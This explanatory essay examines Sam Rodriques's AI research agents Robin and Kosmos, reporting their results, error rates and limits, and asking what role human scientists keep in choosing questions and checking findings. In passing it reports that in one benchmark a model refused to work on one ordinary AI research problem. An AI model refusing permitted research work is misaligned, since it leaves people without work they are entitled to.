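# Sam Rodriques on what human scientists will do once AI agents do research

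## Rodriques, his AI scientists and the work they already do

Sam Rodriques is a physicist and bioengineer who builds AI systems to do biological research. He expects AI agents (language models that use tools such as search and code over many steps to complete a task) to produce most good hypotheses and do most data analysis, while people decide what is worth pursuing and check the results. He received his doctorate in physics from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 2019, according to the Milken Institute's biography, *Samuel Rodriques*, and later became a group leader at the Francis Crick Institute's *Applied Biotechnology Laboratory* in London. In 2023 he and Andrew White, who had helped build an early chemistry agent, ChemCrow, founded FutureHouse, a nonprofit laboratory in San Francisco funded mostly by Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google. Two years later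 they spun out a company, Edison Scientific. Rodriques is chief executive of both.

Rodriques sells the tools he makes forecasts about. In *Announcing Edison Scientific*, Rodriques and White (2025) wrote that they started the company because executives at six of the ten largest drug companies had asked about the agents, and because they did not want to spend charitable money on payment systems and customer support. They promised strict controls on conflicts of interest for as long as they run both organizations. A month later, in *We Raised $70M to Accelerate Science*, Rodriques and White (2025) announced the company's first large investment. In June 2026, Edison Scientific (2026) announced a partnership to launch biotechnology companies with the help of Kosmos, its main product. If laboratories come to work the way Rodriques predicts, Edison will have many customers. That is a good reason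 to look closely at what his systems did and what people did alongside them, though it doesn't make him wrong.

### The plan of 2023

The forecast began as a plan in *Announcing FutureHouse*, where Rodriques (2023) set a ten-year goal of building "semi-autonomous AIs for scientific research". He wrote that these systems would augment human intelligence and let every scientist perform 10 or 100 times more experiments and analyses than was possible then.

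His reason was a shortage of human effort. Biologists could already test tens or hundreds of thousands of hypotheses in a single experiment, but no individual had time to think up that many, or to read the thousands of biology papers that appear each day. He also saw data and computing power as bottlenecks, but effort was the one that language models might relieve, because scientists record what they know in language. The idea went back to his doctoral work on the brain. He told Winn, in *Accelerating scientific discovery with AI*, that scientists could hold every fact needed to explain the brain and still not realise it, "because nobody has time to read all the literature".

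In the same statement, Rodriques gave human scientists a second role, as the standard against which to build AI scientists. He argued that science, unlike Go and StarCraft, has no rules, rewards or manual, so people working on real projects are the closest available thing to ground truth. FutureHouse therefore planned its own wet lab (a laboratory for physical experiments on cells, molecules or animals), staffed by small teams. He added that seniority and tenure might blur within these teams.

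FutureHouse later divided the automation of science into four layers. At the top is a human with a "Quest", a broad aim such as working out how the brain works or learning to deliver any gene to any cell in the body. Below the human is the AI scientist, which works in a loop, building a model of what is known, generating hypotheses from it and updating it when new data come in. The third layer holds AI assistants, agents that do a specific job such as searching the literature for every example of something or analysing one dataset. The bottom layer consists of tools, which include laboratory experiments and predictive models such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. FutureHouse classes experiments as tools even though people have mostly carried them out in its own projects.

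People use the term "AI scientist" loosely. White has proposed a strict definition, set out in FutureHouse's *What is an AI Scientist?*, under which the system is given no more than a general direction of discovery and must produce experimental results, an analysis and a paper describing a novel discovery that could pass peer review in its field. "No system has fully cleared it yet, including ours," FutureHouse says, although it calls Kosmos an AI scientist later on the same page. In that looser, more common sense, an AI scientist is a system that takes a broad research question and returns hypotheses, analyses and findings, whether or not it does the experiments itself.

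Progress was faster than the founders expected. In 2023 no AI system could complete even the simplest task in FutureHouse's "Challenge Book", a list that began with tasks like designing primers to clone a gene. Two years later, when they had two systems to show, Rodriques and White recalled that they had expected to need ten years to build agents that could do research even semi-autonomously.

### Robin

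Robin was the earlier of the two, and who did what is easier to see in it. It coordinates three agents. Crow and Falcon search and summarise the literature, with Falcon writing the longer summaries, and Finch analyses experimental data. In *Robin*, Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2025), including Rodriques, applied the system to dry age-related macular degeneration, a leading cause of irreversible sight loss in developed countries.

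The researchers entered the name of the disease. Robin used 151 papers to propose ten mechanisms that might cause it. For each mechanism, it wrote a report on a laboratory test in cells that could show whether a drug helped. A language model compared the reports in pairs to choose a winner. The winning idea concerned the retinal pigment epithelium, a layer of cells behind the retina that swallows and digests debris shed by light-sensing cells, a process called phagocytosis. Robin proposed looking for drugs that increase this process. It then searched about 400 more papers, suggested 30 existing drugs or compounds, and had Falcon write an evaluation of each.

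Robin ranked the 30 candidates by comparing them in pairs. Thirty candidates make 435 possible pairs, but for any list longer than 25 the system draws 300 pairs at random and has the judge pick a winner in each. It then fits a standard statistical model (Bradley-Terry-Luce) that gives every candidate *i* a strength *s_i*, such that the probability of *i* beating *j* is *s_i* / (*s_i* + *s_j*), and ranks the candidates by strength. Domain experts had earlier compared pairs of Robin's hypotheses, and another language model had turned their choices into the judge's instructions. On average, about seven of the judge's top ten were also in the experts' top ten.

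The human researchers then picked the top five entries for testing: exendin-4, fingolimod, the protein MFGE8, Y-27632, and a combination of AICAR and TUDCA. (Rodriques's announcement gives ten for this first round.) Robin had suggested feeding the cells fluorescently labelled fragments of photoreceptors, but the researchers used beads that light up in acid because those were available. They treated a standard line of human retinal cells with each drug for an hour, added the beads, waited three hours and measured how brightly the cells glowed, which indicated how many beads they had swallowed. They uploaded the measurements with a prompt naming the analysis they wanted, and Finch wrote and ran the code. Y-27632, which blocks the enzyme Rho kinase, increased phagocytosis.

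Robin next recommended measuring which genes the treated cells switch on. People again did the experiment and the first stage of data processing, and Finch did the comparison. It found a threefold rise in the activity of ABCA1, a gene for a pump that moves fats out of cells. Robin also proposed a second set of drugs, and the team tested ten of them. The best was ripasudil, another Rho kinase inhibitor, which doctors in Japan already prescribe for glaucoma. In Finch's analysis, it raised phagocytosis 7.5-fold over untreated cells, but a human scientist who analysed the same data got 1.75-fold. Both analyses found an increase, but a gap that wide matters for anyone deciding whether to take the drug further. Ghareeb and colleagues describe only one difference in method, a correction for background signal, which they say was minimal.

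Robin produced the central ideas: the mechanism, the type of test, the drugs and the follow-up experiment. People carried out the physical experiments, but they also chose the disease, decided how far down the ranking to go, changed the material in the test, and worked out the detailed protocols, which Robin could not yet write. So the claim by Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues (2025), in *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin*, that "the intellectual framework was entirely AI-driven" is too strong. Ghareeb and colleagues also acknowledge that Finch relied heavily on prompts engineered by experts. They noticed that Robin nearly always called its agents in the same order, so they rewrote it to follow a fixed sequence of steps set by a programmer.

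The result is early, and nobody has yet shown that ripasudil helps a patient with this disease. *Nature* published the work in May 2026. In an update to their announcement, Rodriques and colleagues reported that the published version includes a validation in cells taken more directly from human tissue and another proposed mechanism, which works through the cells' daily rhythm. According to the journal's press release, Nature Asia's *AI research assistants that may accelerate scientific discovery* (2026), the treatments still need preclinical tests and clinical trials. The release covers Robin and a similar system from Google DeepMind, and both teams told the journal that a scientist would always be in the loop.

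### Kosmos and the six-month estimate

Edison released Kosmos in November 2025. A scientist gives it a research objective and a dataset, and it runs for up to 12 hours without further instructions. Unlike Robin, it does not plan laboratory work for people to carry out between rounds.

Earlier agents lost coherence after a limited number of steps because a language model can hold only so much text at once. Kosmos addresses this with what its makers call a world model, a shared and continually updated record of what the run has learned. Each cycle runs up to ten literature searches and data analyses in parallel (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, 2025, *Kosmos*). The system adds summaries of the results to the world model, which it then uses to propose tasks for the next cycle. In an average run, 36 agents read a total of 1,500 papers and 166 agents write 42,000 lines of code. At the end Kosmos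 produces three or four reports in which every statement cites either a paper or the code behind it. Independent scientists judged about four in five of the statements they checked to be accurate.

One of the seven discoveries in the paper shows how a Kosmos run works. Neuroscientists had found that switching on certain neurons in mice cools the brain and protects it from injury. They had measured the small molecules in the brains of 17 mice but had not yet published the work. The team gave Kosmos these measurements and asked which metabolic changes might explain the protection. Kosmos compared the groups of mice and found that cooling most altered the pathway that handles nucleotides, the building blocks of DNA and RNA. The pathway's raw materials had decreased while its finished products had increased, which suggested that the cells were recycling old nucleotides. Kosmos then searched the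 literature and found the same recycling in other cells short of oxygen or warmth. The neuroscientists had reached the same conclusion. Kosmos also tried to rule out the rival explanation, that the cells were making new nucleotides from scratch. But the measurements came from a single moment, and Mitchener and colleagues accept that such data can't establish how fast a pathway is running, which would require more work with the mice.

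Edison's best-known claim for Kosmos is that one run does six months of a scientist's work. Rodriques and Hinks (2025) say in *Kosmos* that the number shocked them. They ran Kosmos on objectives supplied by early users, gave the users the output, and asked how long they would have needed to reach the same conclusions. Seven scientists answered, and their average estimate was 6.14 months, with a standard deviation of about two and a half months. The respondents came from academic groups collaborating with the company, and members of such groups are among the paper's authors.

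Rodriques and Hinks call human estimates of time saved "intrinsically suspect" and offer two checks. First, three of the seven discoveries repeated earlier human work that had taken about four months in each case, though Rodriques and Hinks admit they do not know how much of that time went on the one finding. (In Hard Fork's podcast episode *Where Is All the A.I.-Driven Scientific Progress?* (2025), Rodriques described the six-month figure as the time researchers had originally needed, which fits this check better than it fits the poll.) Second, they add up the hours. If a paper takes 15 minutes to read and an analysis takes two hours, then 1,500 papers take 375 hours and 166 analyses take 332, for a total of about 707 hours, or 4.1 months of full-time work.

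The tally measures how much work Kosmos does, not how much a person would have needed to do. More than half of it is reading, and a specialist who knew the field would probably reach the same finding with far fewer than 1,500 papers. The tally also includes wasted effort. Rodriques and Hinks warn that Kosmos "often goes down rabbit holes", and in their experience longer runs are more prone to this. The users' estimates roughly doubled between the fifth cycle and the twentieth, but the authors suspect that with enough cycles the value of a run would start to fall. It still seems fair to credit a run with some months of work, at least when it goes well. On its website FutureHouse says, without these caveats, that its AI scientist can accomplish in one day what human scientists accomplish in six months.

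None of these figures includes the work done before the run. In every case, people had already chosen the question and collected and organized the data. For a study of Alzheimer's disease, researchers had cut neurons out of donated brains in pools of 20, measured their proteins, checked the quality of the results and arranged the samples by how far the disease had progressed. Mitchener and colleagues found that preparing the same data differently led some early runs to different results, and that the direction of a run was sensitive to the wording of the objective. Kosmos also could not fetch public datasets itself, and a scientist who saw a run going wrong could not correct it midway.

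On Hard Fork, Rodriques said that science consists of deciding what data to gather, gathering them, and drawing conclusions, and that Kosmos is for "step number three". Robin also helped with the first step, since it proposed its own experiments. To explain what Kosmos does, he recalled the end of his doctorate in 2019, when he had a huge dataset, badly wanted to graduate, and spent six months at his desk analysing it and reading papers. He would now hand those six months of work to Kosmos. That would not cover the years he spent deciding what to measure in the brain and then measuring it.

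## Who decides what to study: human direction and machine-made hypotheses

In 2024 an interviewer for Freethink's *Can we automate science?* asked Rodriques what people would do in a fully automated research laboratory. He said they would sit at laptops while AI workers searched the literature, analysed data and operated robots. The people would look at the results and think about what they wanted. An agent might tell them there were "five really good directions to go here", and a human would have to choose.

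He gave two reasons. The first was moral. He called himself a humanist and said that AI is a tool for furthering "the cause of humanity", so people should decide what it does. The second was financial. FutureHouse was already running experiments that could cost $100,000 in AI models alone, and he expected resources always to be short, so someone would have to allocate them. Better models would not end the shortage. On Hard Fork in December 2025, he said that even with infinite intelligence, people could learn some facts about the world only through experiments, which cost money.

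But scarcity only means that somebody or something has to choose, not that a person should. A charity that wanted the most cures for its money might do well to let whichever system most often picked successful projects make the choice, and Rodriques does not think people pick especially well. On Hard Fork he ridiculed the idea that drug companies plan every clinical trial as well as existing knowledge allows, even though the trials cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

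People might be the right ones to choose what to study because research exists to serve their values, or because they are better judges of which research will succeed. Only the argument from judgement weakens as models improve. Rodriques's humanism is an argument from values, but the laboratory he imagines already leaves much of the judging to machines, because an agent that offers five directions has discarded all the others. Robin worked in much the same way. People chose the disease based on values, since biology doesn't make blindness more important than baldness. Once Robin had ranked its candidate drugs, the main decision left to people was how many to test.

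### A hundred thousand ideas

In the same interview, Rodriques said that language models would become better than people at coming up with ideas, but weren't yet. He rated their ideas above those of a random person and probably below an expert's.

Rodriques thinks most inventions are a short step from something people have already seen. Whoever invented the wheel had probably noticed that a heavy object moves more easily over tree branches, and the inventors of the steam engine knew that falling water could turn a wheel. If so, a model that produces enough variations on existing knowledge will eventually produce the right one. He gave the example of Einstein's idea that light travels at the same speed for every observer. He guessed that a model able to generate 100,000 ideas might have come up with that one, and that if it could analyse them all, it would pick out "the one that works".

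Nearly everything depends on that last step, because even a program that strung words together at random would eventually produce the theory of relativity. Suppose that exactly one of the 100,000 ideas is right, and that a filter always keeps the right idea and rejects 99 percent of the wrong ones. About 1,000 wrong ideas would remain. If each takes a month to test, one laboratory could need more than 80 years to test them one at a time. To let only one wrong idea through, the filter could make no more than one mistake in 100,000.

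Relativity would have been especially hard to pick out. The Dutch physicist Hendrik Lorentz had already worked out the key equations, which he explained as effects of motion through an invisible medium, the ether. Experiments could not distinguish his interpretation from Einstein's, as discussed in *Michael Nielsen*, a Dwarkesh Podcast interview with a pioneer of quantum computing. Einstein claimed that he had not heard of the Michelson-Morley experiment, which failed to detect motion through the ether, until after he had his theory. A filter that looked only at the data would have scored the two interpretations equally. To prefer Einstein's, it would have had to weigh simplicity, or where the idea might lead. Scientists call this kind of judgement taste, meaning a sense of which questions, hypotheses and results are worth pursuing.

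In biology, an experiment can more often decide between rival hypotheses. Rodriques calls experiments an "oracle" and warns against replacing them with a simulated laboratory, because the model would learn the simulator. Zitnik (2026) points out in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* that generating and scoring huge numbers of candidates has worked in mathematics and program search, where a check costs almost nothing. But each biomedical test is slow, expensive and only partly informative.

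In Latent Space's *Automating Science* (2026), White described how FutureHouse dealt with this. The team first experimented with "tiling trees", a method invented by Ed Boyden, Rodriques's doctoral adviser. It splits a goal into the possible methods, each method into the possible materials, and so on until the branches cover every option. Some of the resulting hypotheses made no sense, and testing every one would have wasted a great deal of effort. With Robin, the team again listed many ideas but used the literature and existing data to narrow them down. White thinks a language model can now reject hopeless hypotheses about as well as an expert.

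Picking the best of several plausible hypotheses is harder, but an AI agent can sometimes do it. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) describes how José Penadés, a microbiologist at Imperial College London, asked Co-Scientist, the company's research agent, how a family of superbugs spreads antibiotic resistance. His team had spent most of a decade working out the answer and had not published it. Within two days Co-Scientist returned five ranked explanations, with the team's own at the top. Penadés had supplied the question, and he could recognise the answer because his team had already found it.

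The ideas may also vary less than one would expect from their number. In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked 26 language models to propose hypotheses about the puzzles in recent preprints, most of them in biology. Models that answer without extended reasoning produced ideas so alike that the researchers call them a "hivemind". Reasoning models produced more varied ideas. But all the models proposed null hypotheses, which hold that something has no effect, less often than the preprints' human authors did. Asking a model for 100,000 ideas may not help much if it seldom proposes that a drug does nothing.

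### Accidents and first-year students

Many discoveries in biology began as accidents, and Rodriques told Freethink that AI would bring more of them. "Imagine that we can systematize the process of accidents," he said. He was less certain later, on Hard Fork. Asked whether AI would preserve serendipity or optimise it away, he said nobody knows yet. He guessed that it would survive, because people and machines will keep making mistakes. As he understands the story, penicillin came from spores that blew through an open window onto a dish of bacteria.

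He also said that first-year graduate students "have no idea what to do", so they try things that nobody who knew the field would think of. He considers this a huge source of progress. Adding noise to an AI scientist could have a similar effect. He compared this with evolution, in which a random protein that does nothing may later turn out to be useful.

Adding noise to a language model is easy, but the filter in the 100,000-ideas argument is meant to remove it. If an agent checks each hypothesis against published papers and drops the ones that look wrong, it will tend to drop the very ideas a first-year student would have tried. Evolution can test random variants because there are so many organisms and nobody pays for the failures, whereas a laboratory has to pay for its failed experiments. To deliberately make room for useful accidents, someone would have to set aside part of the budget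 for experiments that the filter ranks badly. That is another decision about resources, and Rodriques has not said how large the share should be.

### His forecasts so far

In the 2024 interview, Rodriques thought that AI could produce "really high-quality discoveries" within two to three years, by 2026 or 2027. This has already happened in mathematics. According to The Transmitter's *Mass-produced science is coming. What happens to scientists?*, OpenAI announced in May 2026 that one of its models had solved an 80-year-old conjecture with methods from another branch of mathematics, which human experts had missed. The case is less clear in biology, where Robin's best candidate, ripasudil, has not yet been tested in clinical trials for blindness.

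He was also "reasonably confident" that AI would make Nobel Prize-winning discoveries by 2050, and named biology and machine learning as the likely fields. He thought this forecast could fail only if AI stopped improving, which it had not done as of 2026.

Rodriques also made a bolder forecast in 2024, that agents like FutureHouse's would generate most of the high-quality hypotheses in science by 2026 or 2027. On Hard Fork in December 2025, he admitted that he had thought he was overhyping when he made it. He now believed it might come true after all, though he called 2026 ambitious and 2027 plausible.

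With 2026 nearly over, the forecast is hard to judge because there is no agreed way to count good hypotheses. In the same conversation, Rodriques said that most laboratories were probably still working as they always had, and would for a while. The forecast and this remark could both be true if a few groups' agents produced huge numbers of good hypotheses that hardly anyone tested. But if a hypothesis counts as high-quality only once an experiment has supported it, 2027 looks too early.

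### Whether machines can learn taste

Rodriques and White spent many Monday mornings arguing about scientific taste. White told Latent Space that they eventually decided to do "the dumbest thing", which was to show people hypotheses written by their agents, ask which they liked, and train on the answers. This went badly because people responded to a hypothesis's tone, the number of specific facts and figures it contained, and whether the experiment looked feasible. They paid little attention to what would change in the world if the hypothesis turned out to be true or false.

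White became more sceptical of human ratings after Robin. The specialists roughly agreed on the top ten hypotheses, but beyond that their preferences were "kind of noise", and their favourite was not the one that led to ripasudil. He now trusts later evidence more. When a Kosmos user downloads one discovery and ignores another, the team can trace that choice back to the hypothesis behind it. They can use an experiment's success or failure in the same way. White said in January 2026 that they were still working on this. A download still reflects a human preference, but the user has seen the analysis before choosing.

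Bao and colleagues had more success with ratings, on a much larger scale. They collected 25,139 sets of ratings from 6,749 scientists, who judged hypotheses that AI had generated from their own papers. Existing language models predicted the ratings poorly, and every existing method performed near chance at picking which of two hypotheses a scientist had found more novel. They then trained a fairly small open model on the ratings. In biology, it picked the hypothesis the scientist had rated higher 69 percent of the time for novelty, 62 percent for feasibility and 67 percent for the probability of being true. For comparison, two human reviewers judging the same pair of conference submissions agree about 61 percent of the time.

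So a model can learn to predict what scientists will say about an idea. White complained that what they say is a poor guide to what matters, and Bao and colleagues' data give him some support. The scientists preferred ideas that resembled their own. When they decided whether to adopt an idea, its probability of being true counted more than twice as much as its novelty, and a model trained on their ratings would learn the same caution.

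Models do worse at judging whole research proposals. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced AI safety researchers to score proposals written by a language model, and kept 92 pairs with a clear favourite. The best model chose the favourite 60 percent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 percent for human researchers.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured results instead of opinions. It uses eight open-ended problems in AI research, such as selecting training data for a language model. The model being tested acts as the researcher and describes an experiment in words. A separate coding agent, the same one in every run, carries out the experiment on a single chip and reports back. The model then decides what to try next, and continues until it has used 40 hours of computing or 120 hours have passed.

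For comparison, 24 human experts worked under the same conditions, without AI help in designing experiments or interpreting results. At least two attempted each problem, and the best attempt became the standard. To compare a model with the best expert, Jaffe and Sherburn take the lower of the two final scores and divide the computing time the expert needed to reach it by the computing time the model needed. If the expert used all 40 hours to reach a score that the model reached in 20, the model gets a 2.

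Anthropic's Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3 (95 percent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), and a run cost about a thirtieth as much as an expert's. The average excludes one problem, which the model refused to work on. Among leading models, this measure of efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

That is strong evidence that a model can beat good researchers at choosing the next experiment, at least in AI research. It is weaker evidence about biology, where results may take weeks and be noisy. Jaffe and Sherburn designed their problems to give quick, clean scores. When they hid the scoring method on four of them, the score of Opus 5.0, an earlier model, fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although with so few problems the drop could be due to chance. They also classified 540 of the models' submissions and found none with a newly invented component, but the human experts invented nothing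 either. People chose every problem, and although Jaffe and Sherburn count choosing problems as part of research taste, they did not test it.

Google DeepMind reports a small comparison between its Co-Scientist agent and Gary Peltz of Stanford University, who was looking for existing drugs that might treat liver fibrosis, a form of scarring. Peltz picked two drugs based on the literature and decades of experience, and Co-Scientist picked three. Neither of his drugs showed any benefit in human liver cells, while two of the agent's blocked the scarring and helped the cells regenerate. The comparison is weak evidence on its own, because it covers one expert and five drugs and was reported by the company that makes the agent. White doubts that superior judgement matters much in biology. He thinks the top 1 percent of people at predicting experimental results do about as well as the top quarter.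 If he is right, even a brilliant scientist or model has little advantage in choosing among sensible experiments, and the case for human direction has to rest on something other than skill.

### Whose questions count

In *The Mirage of Autonomous AI Scientists*, Tan (2025) bases the case for human direction on values. Tan argues that science has no worth of its own ("a tree doesn't prioritize climate research") and that people express human needs and priorities when they call a problem important or a result a breakthrough. Like Rodriques, Tan treats science as a problem of allocating scarce resources, but goes further and says that people cannot delegate the choices at all, because nobody can hold a machine accountable, however well it chooses. Tan also thinks that choosing once among five directions is not enough, and that scientists must keep selecting as the work unfolds and drop the lines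 that stop looking promising.

Accountability is a good reason for a person to approve the decision, but a weaker reason for them to work it out themselves, since people are often accountable for decisions they made on someone else's advice. A scientist who always accepted an agent's first recommendation would still be accountable for it, but would hardly be directing the research.

White says people who want a material strong enough for a space elevator could state the goal, stay out of the research and follow the recipe at the end. But an answer to a question like the origin of life has to reach human minds to be worth anything. He thinks science is in some ways like art and expects scientists, who make up much of its audience, to keep taking part. When the interviewer pressed him on why a human had to be involved, he answered that someone must say whether the science is good or bad, but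 then wavered and said, "Maybe there is no point for humans."

The essay in The Transmitter raises a more serious challenge. Its author expects people to steer research only until AI is better than they are at identifying which scientific questions they want answered. On this view, human values should still determine what gets studied, but humans would no longer make the decision, because a machine might be better at finding out what people value. For example, a system that had processed millions of patients' accounts of their illnesses might identify what patients want much more accurately than a committee of biologists, who have only a rough idea.

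One reply is that people often don't know what they want until they have argued about it. In Baig and colleagues' study, researchers agreed about proposals 53 percent of the time before discussing them. Agreement rose to 68 percent after they had talked in pairs and the team had kept only the confident judgements. Some had misread a proposal, but others had disagreed about whether a technique would work. A good enough model might predict how such a discussion would end, but people want a say as well as a good outcome, just as few voters would give up an election for an accurate forecast of its result.

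If humans should choose for that reason, though, scientists have no special claim to the role. Patients, and the taxpayers who fund much of the work, have values too. Google DeepMind describes the problem on a national scale, where agents might propose the top hypotheses for an entire field, each with a very expensive plan for testing it, and public funders would have to fit them into their budgets. In 2024, Rodriques described "the human" choosing among five directions but did not specify who that would be.

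## Who checks the results and runs the experiments

Rodriques told Hard Fork that Kosmos is right about 80 percent of the time, and that he thinks a person given the same work would be right about as often. Either way, he said, anyone who publishes a finding had better check it, as they would check a friend's work. At best, they can be as sure of it as if they had done the work themselves, which still isn't certainty. In *Meet the Humans Building AI Scientists* (2025), Duoto asked him how anyone could trust an agent that sounds authoritative. Rodriques replied that people sound authoritative too, and that he suspected those who trust models without thinking also trust other people without questioning them.

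He also told Hard Fork that checking work will always be faster than producing it, "by a lot". For now, Kosmos users spend a long time reading and understanding what a run has found, then do their own analyses or experiments to convince themselves. He expects this manual work to shrink "pretty soon". White, Skarlinski and colleagues wrote in *How We Built Kosmos* (May 2026) that the improved system feels like "a competent colleague" and can propose and validate hypotheses at the level of experts. By Rodriques's standard, though, a competent colleague's work still needs checking before publication.

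### What 80 percent means

The figure matches an evaluation by Mitchener and colleagues, who gave expert scientists 102 statements from three Kosmos reports. Without seeing the code or papers behind a statement, the scientists repeated the analysis in their own way or searched the literature, then marked the statement as supported or refuted. They marked 79.4 percent of all the statements as supported. The share was 85.5 percent for statements based on data analysis, 82.1 percent for those based on the literature, and only 57.9 percent for those that interpreted the two together.

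These percentages imply 47 correct statements out of 55 for data analysis, 23 out of 28 for literature and 11 out of 19 for interpretation. With so few interpretations, their true accuracy rate could be anywhere from about 36 to 77 percent, but chance alone probably doesn't explain why they were less accurate than the other statements. Mitchener and colleagues suspect that Kosmos treats statistically significant results as if they were scientifically valuable. The evaluators also noticed that it tends to make claims that are too strong.

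In one of the paper's seven discoveries, Kosmos's calculation held up but its explanation was doubtful. Kosmos used genetic data to look for proteins that might cause or prevent scarring of the heart muscle, and concluded that one called SOD2 protects against it. A human analysis of the same data found an effect of nearly the same size. Kosmos then proposed that a DNA variant changes the amount of SOD2 by disrupting a site where a small RNA molecule binds. But current databases predict no binding site for that molecule at that spot.

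So people are needed most to draw conclusions from results. Interpretations are also harder to check than calculations, because there is no code to rerun. Edison Scientific's *Announcing Kosmos* promotes the citations in Kosmos's reports, which save time, but the results of correct code can still be misinterpreted. Mitchener and colleagues acknowledge that there is no reliable automated way to determine whether one of Kosmos's claims is accurate, new and important.

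A run typically produces three or four accounts of discoveries, each containing about 25 claims. At the measured error rate, about 15 to 20 claims across the whole run would be wrong, and nothing would mark which ones. Many would be harmless details, but Vivek Natarajan, who helps lead work on Co-Scientist, told Google DeepMind that a single invented claim on page 10 can invalidate everything. He wants agents to flag uncertainty, much as AlphaFold gives a confidence score for each part of a predicted protein. A checker could then start with the least certain claims. Nobody has yet made such scores reliable for open-ended scientific reasoning.

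### One scientist, 40 runs

Even very fast checking takes a lot of time when there are many runs. Suppose, for illustration, that a Kosmos run does six months of work, or 130 working days, and that checking it takes 5 percent as long. A scientist would then need 6.5 days to check each run, and could check 40 runs in a year of 260 working days by doing nothing else. A laboratory could start 40 runs in an afternoon, for $8,000 at the promotional price of $200 per run that Edison charged in December 2025.

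More generally, if checking takes a fraction *f* of the time the work would have taken a person, one scientist can check 2/*f* runs a year. If *f* fell to 1 percent, that would be 200 runs. Even 40 runs would amount to 20 years of human work if Edison's six-month estimate is right, so a laboratory limited by checking would still be very productive. Rodriques can be right that checking is much faster than doing the work by hand, and unchecked results can still pile up, because agents produce them faster than people can check them.

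### Agents as checkers

Rodriques wants agents to do some of the checking. He told Freethink that biological findings fail to replicate because something goes wrong in the laboratory or because somebody analyses the data incorrectly. Fraud can be behind either, but he thinks incompetence and ordinary variability are more common. He expects errors in analysis to be easier to solve. If a paper's analysis looks doubtful, an agent can download the data and redo it, which human readers should do but never have time for. He admitted to Duoto that invented data would be as hard for a model to detect as for a person.

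He also thinks agents could end p-hacking. A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there were no real effect, and scientists usually call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05. Someone who runs 20 independent tests on pure noise has a 64 percent chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of finding at least one significant result. P-hacking means publishing that result and not reporting the rest. Rodriques would have an agent run 100 analyses and report the whole distribution of p-values. If the tests are independent and there is no effect, the values should spread evenly between 0 and 1, with about five below 0.05. If the effect is real and strong, most should be close to zero.

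This would be an improvement where a result depends on the method of analysis. With Robin's best drug, for example, the agent and a human scientist got very different effects from the same measurements. But 100 analyses of one dataset are not independent, so Rodriques adds that one needs to know how correlated they are. If the 17 mice in an experiment differ by chance, nearly every reasonable analysis may find the same false effect, and correcting it would take more mice rather than more analyses.

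The same capacity makes p-hacking possible on a huge scale. If each of the 166 data analyses in an average Kosmos run tested for one effect that didn't exist, about eight would come out statistically significant by chance, and a system that treats significant results as important might build its report around them.

Something like this may have happened in a discovery that Rodriques said on Hard Fork his team really likes. Kosmos was looking for the mechanism by which a DNA variant protects people from type 2 diabetes. It proposed that the variant changes the binding of ATF3, a protein that controls genes, and so affects SSR1, a gene involved in secreting insulin. As part of the evidence, it compared five genes near the variant with several databases of the genes that such proteins control. One database gave a significant match for ATF3, with a p-value of 0.042, and another gave 0.31. A standard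 correction for just two tests would have lowered the threshold to 0.025, and the match would not have been significant. Human researchers later found other data linking the variant to SSR1, but those data support SSR1's role more than ATF3's.

Kosmos does not always make this mistake. In the heart study it corrected for roughly 1,400 tests, and 31 of the 32 proteins it then called significant were also on the human analysts' list. It can evidently guard against false positives, but a user has to check whether it has done so.

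Mitchener and colleagues also used an agent to retest a finding about ageing brains. Kosmos had studied gene activity in mice of different ages and found that neurons in the entorhinal cortex, where the damage of Alzheimer's disease first appears, make less of a family of enzymes called flippases as they age. It proposed that this leaves a fatty molecule exposed on the outside of the cell, prompting the brain's immune cells to eat the neuron. The researchers had Kosmos's data analysis agent test this claim five times on the original data and five times on another group's mouse data. All ten runs supported the claim, although the changes in the second dataset were smaller. In data from human brains, four runs out of five supported it.

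Repeating the analysis on the original data shows mainly that the agent is consistent, and its prompt already included Kosmos's conclusion. The outside datasets are much better evidence, but people had to find and supply them, and only an experiment could establish that losing flippases is what kills the neurons.

### Ideas waiting for a laboratory

*AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, surveyed 637 researchers in the United States and Britain. They reported that AI saves them an average of nearly seven hours a week, most of which they put back into research. But 44 percent said their main bottleneck had shifted over the past two years towards later stages of research, such as physical experiments and data collection, and 41 percent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown.

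Among respondents who save time with AI, 89 percent said they spend more than a tenth of the saved time checking its output, and 46 percent said they spend more than a quarter, Codreanu told Hall in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*. If checking a Kosmos run took a quarter of the time it saved, the scientist in the earlier example could check eight runs a year instead of 40. The survey answers are self-reports, mostly about more ordinary tools than Kosmos, and the sample may include too many heavy users of AI because the researchers recruited through online panels.

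Scientists' chat records are consistent with this. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), an OpenAI study, analysed more than half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. The scientists asked for clarification, checks or revisions after about a third of their requests, and did so more often when a request called for greater scientific expertise. This is only a rough measure of checking, since a scientist can also verify an answer without telling the chatbot.

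Checking means different things in different fields. Codreanu explained in an interview with Gamble (2026), *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, that in mathematics or computer science it means reviewing a proof or some code. Researchers in health and the life sciences spent the largest share of their saved time on validation, which for them can mean going into the wet lab. Rodriques's rule that checking is always faster holds for analyses, but not for hypotheses that need slow experiments.

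A growing backlog of untested hypotheses is not necessarily bad, because scientists may have more good ideas than before. Codreanu's team did not assess the quality of these hypotheses, though he suspects that many are worth considering. A laboratory still has to choose among them, and *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) recommends weighing how plausible an idea is, what it costs to test and how much the result would reduce uncertainty. About half the researchers in the survey said that AI encourages safer projects in their own work, so some of the backlog may be ideas that are easy to defend but not very interesting.

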